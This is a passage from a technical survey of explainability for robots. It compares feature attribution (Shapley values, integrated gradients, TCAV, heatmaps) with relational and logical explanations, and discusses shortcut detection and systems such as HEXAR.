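| Network A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Rising |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Falling |

With a single input, completeness fixes the score at `f(1) − f(0)`, which is 0.5 for both networks. The score alone therefore can't show whether the robot should squeeze harder, as A implies, or loosen its grip, as B implies.

The theorem extends this to any number of inputs, under four conditions.

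1. The attribution method is complete. It is also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
2. The models under consideration are varied enough to include ones that behave in either of the two ways near `x` and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this condition.
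3. The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of `x` that the question is about.
4. The person draws a conclusion from the attribution alone.

Under these conditions, `specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity`. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the model does not. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

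The guarantee concerns the worst case, and attribution methods may do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of numerical tables and three of images. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

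Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate input, but people read a heatmap by regions, such as the cup or the gripper. Their image result is therefore less damaging for robots than it seems, although their theorem also covers groups of inputs and so applies to regions.

The theorem does not rule out every method. For small enough changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether an input matters. For larger ones, a person can change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that if a model has ten inputs and its output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change matters, with no false alarms. A network can process that many altered images fairly quickly, but a physical robot could not attempt that many grasps.

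Integrated gradients divides up the difference between the input and the baseline exactly, but it does not guarantee predictions about the effects of changes. People nevertheless use feature attributions to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join had no effect on patients' survival.

More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each network, stable from one training run to the next, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. A computer has checked the core of the proof. Suppose a robot has one camera on its wrist and another above the table, and both can see the cup. Two training runs could produce equally good networks, one of which relies mostly on the wrist camera and the other on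 the overhead one. A complete ranking that is faithful to each network has to differ between them, so it cannot also be stable. The theorem does not undermine an attribution for one particular robot, whose network is fixed, but an engineer who retrains the network should not expect the old heatmaps to apply.

### Attribution for robots in 2026

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints or gripper, and output movements. Attribution for these models has to cover several kinds of input at once. It also has to account for time, because a small error in one movement changes the camera images that follow.

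Kim and Park (2026) handle both problems with Shapley values in *IMPACT-VLA*. They divide a successful run into phases, such as reaching and lifting, and treat each kind of input in each phase as a player. The payoff is whether the robot completes the task. To remove a player, they replace its input with something uninformative, such as an average image or an empty instruction, and let the simulated robot continue from whatever state results. Half of their 30 tasks had five phases and four kinds of input, which makes 20 players and about a million possible sets of players. Sampling 128 orders of the players reduces this to 2,688 runs.

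In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important kind of input changed at least once during the run. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and the robot's own position mattered more later. A single score for each input over the whole task would have hidden these changes.

To check their attribution scores, Kim and Park removed the highest-ranked inputs and measured how far the success rate fell, on a scale where higher is better. Their method scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a ranking based on how much the next movement changed and 0.28 for a random ranking. But removing one input at a time scored 0.78, which was not clearly worse than their method. Rankings made by replacing the removed inputs with average, grey, blurred or noisy values had correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 with one another, so the broad order is fairly robust, although the exact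 scores depend on the replacement.

*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) combines gradients with attention weights, which control how much each part of the input feeds into the next stage of the network. It produces heatmaps over the image, the words and the robot's state in a single backward pass. The researchers then hid the highest-scoring image patches from the network while a simulated robot worked. The table gives the success rate with 10% of the image hidden.

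| Which patches they hid | Meta-World (50 tasks) | LIBERO (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Highest by attention alone, early layers | 35.4% | 41.5% |
| Highest by Agrawal and colleagues' method | 18.8% | 59.5% |

Both methods find patches that the robot needs, since hiding those does far more harm than hiding random ones. Which method is better depends on the set of tasks and on the measure. On Meta-World, hiding the patches chosen by attention alone caused fewer failures but changed the robot's next movements slightly more. Agrawal and colleagues tuned their method using this kind of test and left the other one untuned, so the comparison somewhat favours theirs.

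Even an accurate heatmap can be hard to interpret. The heatmaps that Agrawal and colleagues produced often highlighted the corners of the image, which contained nothing relevant to the task. They explain that this type of network tends to store information about the whole scene in patches that have little content of their own. If so, the robot does depend on those patches, but a person who looked there for the reason behind its action would see only a bit of wall. In another run, the instruction was to put the bowl on the plate. The word "bowl" scored highly, but the object highlighted most strongly in the image was a bottle.

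Other researchers compare heatmaps with what people consider important. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) marked the relevant regions by hand at 200 points where a robot had to choose its next move, then checked how much of each heatmap's brightest area fell inside them. For the brightest 1% of pixels, the overlap was 48% to 66% for heatmaps made by blurring parts of the image and measuring the change in the robot's path, and 42% to 52% for those made with integrated gradients. They infer that the four models they tested respond about as much to irrelevant things as to relevant ones.

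That inference needs more evidence, because a mismatch could also mean that the map is inaccurate. The human markings show what a sensible navigator would use, so agreement with them shows that a map is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) improves on this design by also recording whether the model's action was acceptable, so researchers can check whether maps highlight the landmark in the instruction more often when it was.

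If a cup stood in the same place throughout training, the network may have learned to reach for the cup or for that place, and the heatmap would highlight the cup in both cases. Studying the network's internal features does not necessarily help. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that when an object and its location always occur together in training, every feature the network learns mixes the two. An engineer can find out which one the network learned to reach for by moving the cup and watching where the arm goes.

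## The same decision explained both ways

Suppose a large block rests on a small rubber duck, and the tabletop robot judges the stack unstable. Two facts count against the stack. The duck has an irregular surface (`R`), and a large object is on a small one (`L`). Someone trying to fix the stack could swap the duck for a small flat block, which removes `R`, or for a much bigger duck, which removes `L`. Whether one swap is enough depends on how the two facts combine.

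Either fact is enough in the robot's program, because the program has a rule about irregular surfaces and a separate default about large objects on small ones.

A robot with different experience might have one narrower rule, which needs both facts:

```
¬stable(A) ← above(A, B), surface(B, irregular),
             size(A, large), size(B, small)
```

A relational explanation can show the difference. The first robot can say that either fact alone would make the stack unstable, so the person has to deal with both. The second can say that the two facts together make it unstable, so one swap is enough.

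### Equal scores from different rules

Now suppose a learned model makes the judgement. It receives `R` and `L` as inputs, each 1 if the fact is present and 0 if absent, and outputs 1 for "unstable".

| Facts present | Output if either is enough | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| `R` only | 1 | 0 |
| `L` only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, a Shapley value averages an input's effect on the output over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If either fact is enough, the first one added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. If both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each fact comes first in one order and second in the other, so each scores ½ under both rules. The scores are correct, but the person can't tell from them whether to make one swap or two.

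The scores also depend on the baseline, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows with the same formula as the gripper example. The person could use a proposed repair as the baseline. If the repair is the bigger duck, the baseline has `R` = 1 and `L` = 0. If either fact is enough, the output is 1 for both the baseline and the real stack, so `R` and `L` each score zero and the repair would have achieved nothing. If both facts are needed, `L` scores 1 and the repair works. But this only amounts to running the model on the repaired stack. If every duck in the training images had a large block on it, the model's output for any other duck may be little better than a guess.

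### Scores for pairs of facts

Defenders of attribution can reply that the two rules differ in how the facts interact, so the explanation should include a score for the pair. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give the example of a network that judges whether a text is positive, where "not" and "good" matter in combination. With only two inputs, the standard Shapley interaction score is

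```
F(both) − F(R only) − F(L only) + F(neither)
```

If either fact alone is enough, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the facts are substitutes. If both are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so they work only together. The reply succeeds here because anyone who can interpret the sign can give the right advice.

It works less well with three facts. If the block is also off-centre, so that all three faults are present, the Shapley interaction of a pair averages over the cases with and without the third fault. Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley–Taylor index partly because the standard interaction scores need not add up to the output.

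| The stack is unstable if it has | Shapley value of each fault | Shapley interaction of each pair | Shapley–Taylor score of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the faults | ⅓ | −½ | −⅔ |
| Any two of them | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| All three | ⅓ | ½ | ⅓ |

With the "any two" rule, a pair counts +1 without the third fault and −1 with it, which averages to zero. A reader could take that zero to mean that the faults act independently. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) makes the same criticism using majority votes over many inputs. The Shapley–Taylor index avoids the zero, but its scores for pairs and single faults are the same under "any two" and "all three". A score for the triple would distinguish the two rules, but ten inputs already give 45 pairs and 120 triples.

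*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) describes a model's output as a sum of "and" effects and "or" effects, and cites earlier work which found that a few large effects are usually enough to approximate the output. A short list of effects like "`R` or `L`" is already close to a rule.

### The smallest set of facts that settles the output

Logical methods for explaining classifiers search for such conditions directly. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) treat a classifier as a function from yes-or-no features to a yes-or-no decision. They define a sufficient reason as a set of the case's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A decision may have several sufficient reasons, and joining them all with "or" gives its complete reason.

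Joao Marques-Silva's research group calls these sets abductive explanations. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) pairs them with contrastive explanations, minimal sets of features that could change the decision if free to vary. For the block on the duck, the sets that were abductive explanations become contrastive ones, and vice versa.

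| | Either fact is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that guarantee "unstable" | `{R}` and `{L}` | `{R, L}` |
| Smallest sets to change | `{R, L}` | `{R}` and `{L}` |

The bottom row gives the advice the person wanted and agrees with Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause. The swap occurs because every set that guarantees the decision must share a feature with every set that could change it. Each kind of set can be computed from the other.

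Darwiche and Hirth also use sufficient reasons to decide which sentences an explanation may contain. They allow "because" only when there is a single sufficient reason. If both facts are needed, one can say that the stack is unstable because of `R` and `L`. If either is enough, one cannot say that it is unstable because of `R` or because of `L`, but one can say that it would be unstable even if the duck were flat, because a large block is on a small object.

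A minimal sufficient set resembles a branch of a belief trace. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) describes such a set as a collection of literals of the form "feature = value", and a branch also ends in a collection of literals. In both cases the literals are enough for the conclusion, and there may be several collections to choose from. If the robot reports only the collection about the duck's surface, the person might swap in a small flat block and find that the robot still calls the stack unstable. The equal Shapley scores would have been more helpful here, since they at least include both facts.

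A branch resembles a sufficient reason but differs from it in three ways. It can contain a superfluous condition that the robot learned by mistake, which a sufficient reason excludes because it is minimal. It also records the rules and intermediate steps the program used, whereas two classifiers that give the same output for every input have the same sufficient reasons, however differently they compute it. Finally, new evidence could overturn a branch that uses the default about large objects on small ones, but a sufficient reason must hold whatever values the remaining features take.

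### Can logic repair the scores?

Marques-Silva's group uses sufficient sets to criticise Shapley values. In one example, the output is 1 whenever the first input is 1. If the first input is 0, the output is −½ or 1½, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, the first input alone determines the output. SHAP, which replaces missing inputs with averages, gives the following values.

| Known inputs | Neither | First | Second | Both |
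|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | ¾ | 1 | 1¼ | 1 |

Learning the first input before the second raises the expected output by ¼, and learning it after the second lowers the expected output by ¼. These changes average to zero, so the first input's score is zero. The second input scores ¼, although changing it would not change the output.

Shapley values correctly divide up the difference between this output and the average one, so *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes too far in concluding from examples of this kind that they are fundamentally flawed as explanations. But a person who asks what settled the decision would get the wrong answer from them. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled (Extended Version)* (2025) proposes keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the expected output with 1 if the known inputs guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. An input then scores zero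 exactly when it appears in no minimal sufficient set.

Létoffé and colleagues measured the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the five highest-ranked inputs under the repaired and ordinary scores. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about irises to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which fits the digits better than the irises. The repair doesn't help with the duck example. A set of known facts guarantees "unstable" in exactly the cases where the model already output 1, so each fact still scores ½ under both rules. This problem comes from giving each input a single number, and no payoff that treats the two facts alike can avoid it.

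### From two facts to hundreds of pixels

Finding sufficient sets is easy with two inputs but hard with an image. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), checking whether a set of inputs is sufficient for a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's method saves time by merging neurons that behave alike and proving sufficiency on the smaller network. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts with all the inputs and removes them one at a time as long as the remaining set is still guaranteed to be sufficient.

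Removing several inputs at once is risky because two inputs can each be irrelevant alone but critical together, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*. In the duck example, if either fact is enough for the decision, the program can ignore `R` or `L`, but not both. Their method computes a bound on the joint effect of a batch of pixels, and frees the batch only if the bound shows that the decision is safe.

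For a network that reads traffic signs, this method produced sets of 322 inputs on average in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 inputs in 185 seconds for the previous best method. For one digit-reading network, a slower version that also guarantees that each set is minimal produced sets of about 114 pixels in about 34 seconds.

These proofs cover only slight changes, of at most 0.05 per pixel for the digits and 0.01 for the signs. They do not show what the network would do if someone replaced the duck. A person also cannot act on a condition made up of 114 pixels. Sufficient sets are most useful when someone has already named the inputs, as with `R` and `L`.

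### Point by point

| | Relational explanation | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | A belief, an action, or an action not taken | One output of a learned model |
| Vocabulary | Named objects, properties, relations and actions | Pixels, image regions, words or other inputs |
| Time and plans | Can link an action to a later one | Usually one output at a time |
| Alternatives | Another action or plan | A baseline input |
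| Generality | The rule covers every object that fits it | The scores cover one input |
| Built beforehand | Vocabulary, rules and software that recognises objects | A trained model and a choice of baseline |
| Typical failure | Ends at an observation, or omits what it has no word for | Highlights a region without showing how it matters, or even whether it does |

Some of these differences are matters of degree. The Shapley values that Kim and Park computed for separate phases of a robot's task cover time, and engineers can average heatmaps over many images to get a more general result. The difference in vocabulary is harder to remove. Attribution for the stability network might highlight the area where the block meets the duck, but the person would still have to guess whether the problem was the duck's shape, its size or a shadow.

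Relational explanation is clear, but it requires someone to define the relevant properties in advance. Someone had to decide that "irregular" was a kind of surface before the robot could use it as a reason. Attribution needs no predefined list of properties and can be applied to a network that nobody designed to be explained. This is a large advantage when nobody thought of the relevant property.

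### Do people who work with robots need relational answers?

Sridharan, in *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, includes among the requirements for robots that they express decisions in human concepts such as beliefs and goals. The essay objects to deep networks that, even when researchers can trace a decision to particular nodes or layers, they often cannot say what the finding means. An argument for relational answers can be built on these points:

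1. People who work with a robot have to predict what it will do and correct its mistakes.
2. To predict it, they need to know the conditions under which it acts.
3. To correct it, they need to say what is wrong in terms that the robot can use.
4. Relational explanations provide such conditions and terms, and feature attribution does not.
5. Therefore, these people need relational explanations.

Someone who shares a table with the robot needs to predict and correct its behavior, but they may not always need explanations to do so. After watching the robot refuse to stack things on three different ducks, most people could predict what it would do with a fourth.

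Conditions help with new cases. A person who knows the rule about irregular surfaces can apply it to a pineapple, while the two equal scores for the duck are not enough to predict what would happen after even one swap. But the robot's usual answers leave out the rule, so the listener still has to generalise. The rule also has to be the one that governs the robot's behaviour. If a neural network made the judgement and the rule only agrees with it in most cases, predictions based on the rule will fail wherever the two differ.

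The argument about correction is stronger for users than for engineers. A user can tell a rule-based robot that this particular duck has a flat back, and the robot can change one literal and plan again, but the same remark doesn't change a network's parameters. An engineer, however, can correct the network by collecting new training images, and a heatmap may help the engineer choose which ones to collect.

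The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only relational explanations provide conditions. Sufficient reasons also state conditions, and they work for any classifier whose inputs have names. The argument supports only the need for an answer that states conditions in words the listener can act on. A relational explanation is the easiest way to get such an answer when the robot already decides with rules, but it may not show a mistake made by a network that supplies the robot's facts.

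### A network that relies on the colour of the table

Suppose engineers trained the stability network on photographs in which most unstable stacks stood on a green table and most stable ones on a brown table, and the network learned to treat green as a sign of instability. Researchers call this a shortcut. It can go unnoticed for a long time because the network does well on similar photographs.

The robot now works at a green table and refuses to put a ball on a stable stack. It says the stack is unstable and, when asked why it believes that, answers, "I observed that the stack is unstable." Both answers are faithful to its program, which received the network's prediction as an observation. The program's vocabulary covers size, surface and shape but not the colour of the table, so no further question will reveal the error. A heatmap of the network's output might highlight the tabletop and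 reveal the error immediately. This is the best case for feature attribution, and no improvement to the belief trace alone would expose the error as well.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on signals they had planted in the images, such as a hospital tag on X-rays. When the researchers knew what to look for, attribution could detect visible signals such as the tag or a pattern of stripes, but it did worse with a blurred background. It also sometimes pointed to a signal that the network did not use. In a study with 200 people, none of the explanations helped participants detect the problem unless someone had told them about the possible signals in advance. A heatmap can therefore help someone who already suspects the table to check, but other people may see nothing odd in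 it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, raise a more basic doubt. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated a dog.

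All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark regardless of which images the network had been trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector.

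This result is damaging, but it doesn't show that all the highlighting was false. Networks that had never seen a watermark dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 on images where it appeared mostly on dogs, so the watermark did affect them. A network may also have to process a watermark to ignore it. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores, which might have shown whether the watermark counted towards "dog". Even so, an engineer who saw a bright watermark on one of these maps could not have concluded that the network had learned a shortcut. Conversely, a plain tabletop has few edges, so a map that mostly follows edges could leave it dark even if the network depends on its colour.

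Averaging over many images may help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into named segments and records the average score of each, so the engineer would get rows for "table", "duck" and "block". This method revealed shortcuts that had hardly any effect on accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also combines maps into a numerical audit, which can find suspicious regions without anyone inspecting each image. Either audit could lead an engineer to the table. To find out whether the table's colour is the problem, the engineer should recolour it in the images, leave the stacks alone and check whether the network's verdict changes.

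### Scores for named concepts

According to *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), a heatmap shows where a model looks but not what it has detected there. Concept-based attribution replaces pixels with properties that people can name. Its best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. An engineer would test the concept "green table" as follows.

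1. Collect some images with green tables and others without.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity `f(x)` of one of its layers.
3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of recordings. The direction `w` that points from "not green" to "green" now represents the concept.
4. For each image of an unstable stack, calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score `h` for "unstable".

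```
sensitivity(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · w
TCAV score     = share of these images with sensitivity above 0
```

A score near 1 means that "green table" pushes almost every such image towards "unstable", and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent influence. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, this was the only explanation that helped participants who knew about the possible signals, and only when the signal was visible.

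The score can be unreliable for concepts that hardly matter. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that different random samples of images give different scores for the same network and concept. If the true sensitivity is zero, a tiny error in `w` can make the measured value positive or negative, and the score counts only the sign. Collecting more images makes `w` more accurate but does not fix this. Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so a sensitivity near zero counts as about half.

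A network can also contain information that it does not use. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that testing concepts one at a time confuses the information a network contains with the information it uses whenever concepts occur together in the test images. They instead calculate how much of the variation in a layer's activity each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the correct answer.

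To test this, they took a network for recognising skin cancer whose training images never showed the edge of a microscope lens, and added that artefact to more and more of the melanoma images used for the audit. Their method always gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. A standard one-concept test gave it up to 12%, although the network could not have learned to rely on it. For networks trained on images with the artefact, the figure from their method rose to 43% as the shortcut became stronger.

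All these methods seem to require somebody to think of "green table" first, the same limitation that stopped the belief trace. Two recent methods partly avoid it. Rane and colleagues also report how much of the variation the supplied concepts leave unexplained. If "size", "surface" and "above" left most of it unexplained, the engineer would have reason to suspect a missing concept, although the network might only be representing the known ones in a way their method cannot capture.

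*Hide and Seek* (2026) measures how much a network relies on genuine concepts as a planted shortcut becomes more common in training. Its scores for those concepts fell along with the network's accuracy on images without the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. None of the three versions of a competing method tracked the change reliably on both sets of images. An engineer could therefore treat an unusually low score for "surface" and "size" as a sign that the robot's decisions depend on something else. The engineer would still have to find out what, and if a heatmap keeps highlighting the table, that would be a good place to start.

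## Robots whose decisions come partly or wholly from neural networks

When a neural network contributes to a robot's decision, the robot can still explain the decision in terms of blocks, cups and rooms, but the explanation may no longer describe what produced it. How accurate the explanation is depends on what the network decides and where the explanation comes from.

### Rules decide and networks fill the gaps

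In *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis describe how the tabletop robot uses its rules before its neural networks to judge whether a stack is stable or whether one object hides another.

1. It tries to work out the answer from its rules.
2. If the rules give no answer, it uses its knowledge of the task to pick out the relevant part of the image. For a question about stability, that might be the stack without the rest of the table.
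3. A neural network trained on such image regions makes the judgement.

Because the robot also learns new rules, the source of a belief can change over time. Suppose the network classifies a stack on a rubber duck as unstable on Monday, and the robot learns the rule about irregular surfaces on Tuesday. If someone asks on Wednesday about Monday's decision and the robot searches its current rules, it will answer that the duck has an irregular surface. That answer is plausible, and the network may even have responded to the duck's surface, but no rule produced Monday's decision. To explain its decisions faithfully, the robot has to record which component supplied each belief when the belief was formed.

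Mota and colleagues suggest that the learned rules help people understand the networks, because both come from the same images. The rules are a reasonable source of hypotheses about the networks, but two models that give the same output for every training image can still give different outputs for a new one. The decision trees that produce the rules use only sizes, surfaces, relations and similar features, so they could produce a sensible rule from the same photographs from which a network learned to base its output on whether the table is green.

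The robot also highlights parts of the camera image when it answers. It starts from the finished answer and marks the objects mentioned there, much as a person might point at them. It marks both cubes after explaining that it picked up the blue cube because the red cube was below it. When it refuses to put a pitcher on the duck, it marks the duck. This helps a listener who isn't sure which cube the robot means. The highlighting looks like a saliency map, but it gives no information about how the vision software recognised the cubes. A user who mistook it for a saliency map could wrongly conclude that a network had relied on the right part of the image.

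The household agent of Dodampegama and Sridharan gets some of its goals from a language model. It asks GPT-4o mini which chores are likely to come next, then plans for the current chore and the predicted one together. On one trip to fetch a board game for guests, it also picked up wine that was on the way. If someone asks why it picked up the wine, the agent can cite its goal, but that goal was a guess. A faithful answer would begin by stating the prediction ("I predicted that we would need it"), as the agent's answers about its teammates already do.

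A separate program checks these guesses against what the agent knows about the household, and it raised their precision from 0.78 to 0.99. On a day when the human was working from home, for example, the language model suggested packing a bag, which the check would have removed. The agent could faithfully explain that deletion by citing the human's plans for the day, since they were the actual reason for it, but it has no comparable explanation for why the language model suggested the bag.

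### A separate explainer for each part

Many robots combine parts that work in very different ways. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) give each part its own explainer and add a selector that chooses which one should answer. They built the system for a TIAGo, a wheeled robot that helps in the home.

| Part of the robot | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and any errors |
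| Navigation | A language model reads the navigation logs |
| Asking people for help | A causal model looks for a change that would have led to success |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time |
| Pizza recommendation | LIME ranks the ingredients by their influence |

If a step has failed or the plan is invalid, the selector automatically chooses the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question.

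Some of these explainers are more faithful than others. The causal model represents how the help skill works, while the language models write whatever seems to fit the logs. The pizza recommender is a decision tree, so the robot could report the branch that led to its recommendation. The researchers instead used LIME, which only approximates the tree, to show that the framework accepts any kind of explainer. That makes sense in a demonstration, but a robot in use should report the branch.

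To test HEXAR, Love and colleagues recreated 20 situations, such as an obstacle blocking the way or a person refusing to help. They ran each with three versions of the task and asked three questions about every run, from "What happened?" to more specific ones, which gave 180 explanations. They compared HEXAR with a version that ran every explainer and merged the answers, and with a single language model that read all the same information. Every language model was phi4, which has 14 billion parameters and runs on a home computer's graphics card.

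| | HEXAR | All explainers, merged | One language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included something false | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Found the cause and added nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.73 seconds | 10.05 seconds | 7.86 seconds |

The researchers had caused the problems themselves, so they could compare each answer with the true cause. That comparison tests faithfulness better than asking people whether the answers sound right. Three of the researchers scored the answers without knowing which system had written them, and they rarely disagreed.

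Merging made the answers worse because the explainers for parts that had worked properly still produced explanations. In one run, the robot could not drive because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged answer included it too, but added a false claim that the plan had been wrong.

The selector chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180. The choice needs no judgement when a step has reported a failure, which makes this result less impressive. The one mistake came when no step had failed but the plan had left out a trip to the living room. When the robot was asked why it had not gone there, the selector chose the navigation explainer, which returned a message that it did not have enough information.

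HEXAR's advantage also depends on the mix of situations. Eight of the 20 were about asking people for help, where the single language model performed poorly and the causal model worked well. For navigation and planning, where HEXAR's explainers are language models, the single model was competitive. A robot that seldom asks for help might gain less from separate explainers.

The researchers inserted the planning errors by hand, so HEXAR could correctly report that a step was missing, but nothing in the planner had caused the omission. The test therefore shows that HEXAR can find the part that went wrong, but not whether it could explain why a learned part made a mistake of its own.

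*Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026) organises the evidence by plan step instead of by component. Software attaches logs, heatmaps and navigation feedback to each step, and a language model then picks the steps relevant to a question and combines their records into an answer. On 180 questions about six plans, the model's choice of steps had an F1 score of 0.91 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A method that needs less computation, comparing numerical representations of the texts, scored 0.62, and keyword matching scored 0.02. In a preliminary study, 30 users tended to prefer the combined explanations to raw logs or to answers from the planner alone. Neither evaluation shows whether the model combines the records correctly, which would need a test with known causes, like HEXAR's.

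### A symbolic model fitted afterwards

Suppose a single neural network chooses all of the tabletop robot's movements directly from camera images. Such a mapping from situations to actions is called a policy. Nobody has given this policy a rule about covered blocks, but software can learn one afterwards and use it in explanations.

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues developed a method of this kind in 2022 and tried it on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It responds when a person proposes an alternative plan, called a foil.

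1. The person supplies useful concepts, such as "has something on top", with examples of each. The system trains a classifier to recognise every concept.
2. The person asks why the robot does not pick up the orange block first. The system tries this in a simulator, and it fails.
3. The system collects simulated situations in which picking up a block succeeded. It discards any condition that was absent from even one of them.
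4. "Nothing is on top of the block" survives, and it is false of the orange block. The system gives this as the reason that the proposal fails.

If the proposal works but takes more effort, the system instead learns which conditions make actions take more effort. Because the classifiers make mistakes, it also estimates how likely its explanation is to be correct.

This gives the person a relational explanation in their own words, which a heatmap cannot do. However, the evidence for it comes from the simulator, not the policy. The network might move the blue block first only because it did so in nearly every training run. If so, it would still start with the blue block when that block was harmlessly on the table. The explanation would be true of the task and give a good reason to move the blue block, but it would not be why the policy moved it.

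Another option is to fit the symbolic model to the policy's own choices. An engineer records what the policy does in many situations and trains a decision tree to imitate it. *Explainable Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2022) applies decision trees in a similar way to a learned model of facts that supports a robot's actions, rather than to the policy itself. The usual check is how often the imitation `g` and the policy `π` choose the same action:

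```
agreement = share of test situations s in which g(s) = π(s)
```

A high agreement rate can be misleading. If a tree agrees with the policy on 95% of single actions, and its errors are independent, it will match a whole sequence of ten actions only about 60% of the time. The rate also depends on which situations the engineer tests. If blocks are covered in only 2% of them, a tree with no rules for covered blocks could still reach 98% while failing on the cases people ask about.

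A tree can match the policy's action in every test situation and still provide the wrong explanation for it. If every irregular object in the test photographs stands on a green table and every flat one on a brown table, then "avoid irregular surfaces" and "avoid green tables" predict the same actions. The engineer has to add situations in which the candidate rules predict different actions, such as a duck on a brown table and a flat block on a green one. A rule that passes many such tests is a good guide to what the robot will do. It may still differ from the calculation inside the network, but someone who only needs to work safely beside the robot could accept that difference.

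### Rewording an answer or composing one

Language models now write many robot explanations. In some systems, another program derives the answer and the model only rewords it, while in others the model also works out the reason.

Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) studied the rewording of robot explanations in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*. A person and a robot arm inspected 12 metal cases for computer drives in a laboratory, and the robot left any case it was unsure about for the person to check. The researchers recorded 18 runs, giving 153 pairs of runs to compare.

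Their software first compares two runs by duration, number of tasks and number of times the robot was unsure. For each measure, it also finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of the recorded values. It classifies a run as typical if all three of its values are in range, and atypical otherwise. The ontology-based method for comparing plans then lists the differences, and gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is instructed to rewrite the list as a shorter text in easier language with the same meaning.

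| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Similarity of the two texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 0.79 |

The most detailed version now takes less than a minute to hear at 150 words a minute, down from about 12 minutes. A standard readability score also improved at the two higher levels. When the researchers asked the model to shorten its most detailed explanations again, it cut them by about half.

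The evidence that the meaning stayed the same is much weaker. The similarity score compares how often each word appears in the two texts, ignoring very common words. "Plan X is shorter than plan Y" and "plan Y is shorter than plan X" would therefore get a perfect score, even though they contradict each other. A correct paraphrase in different words would score badly.

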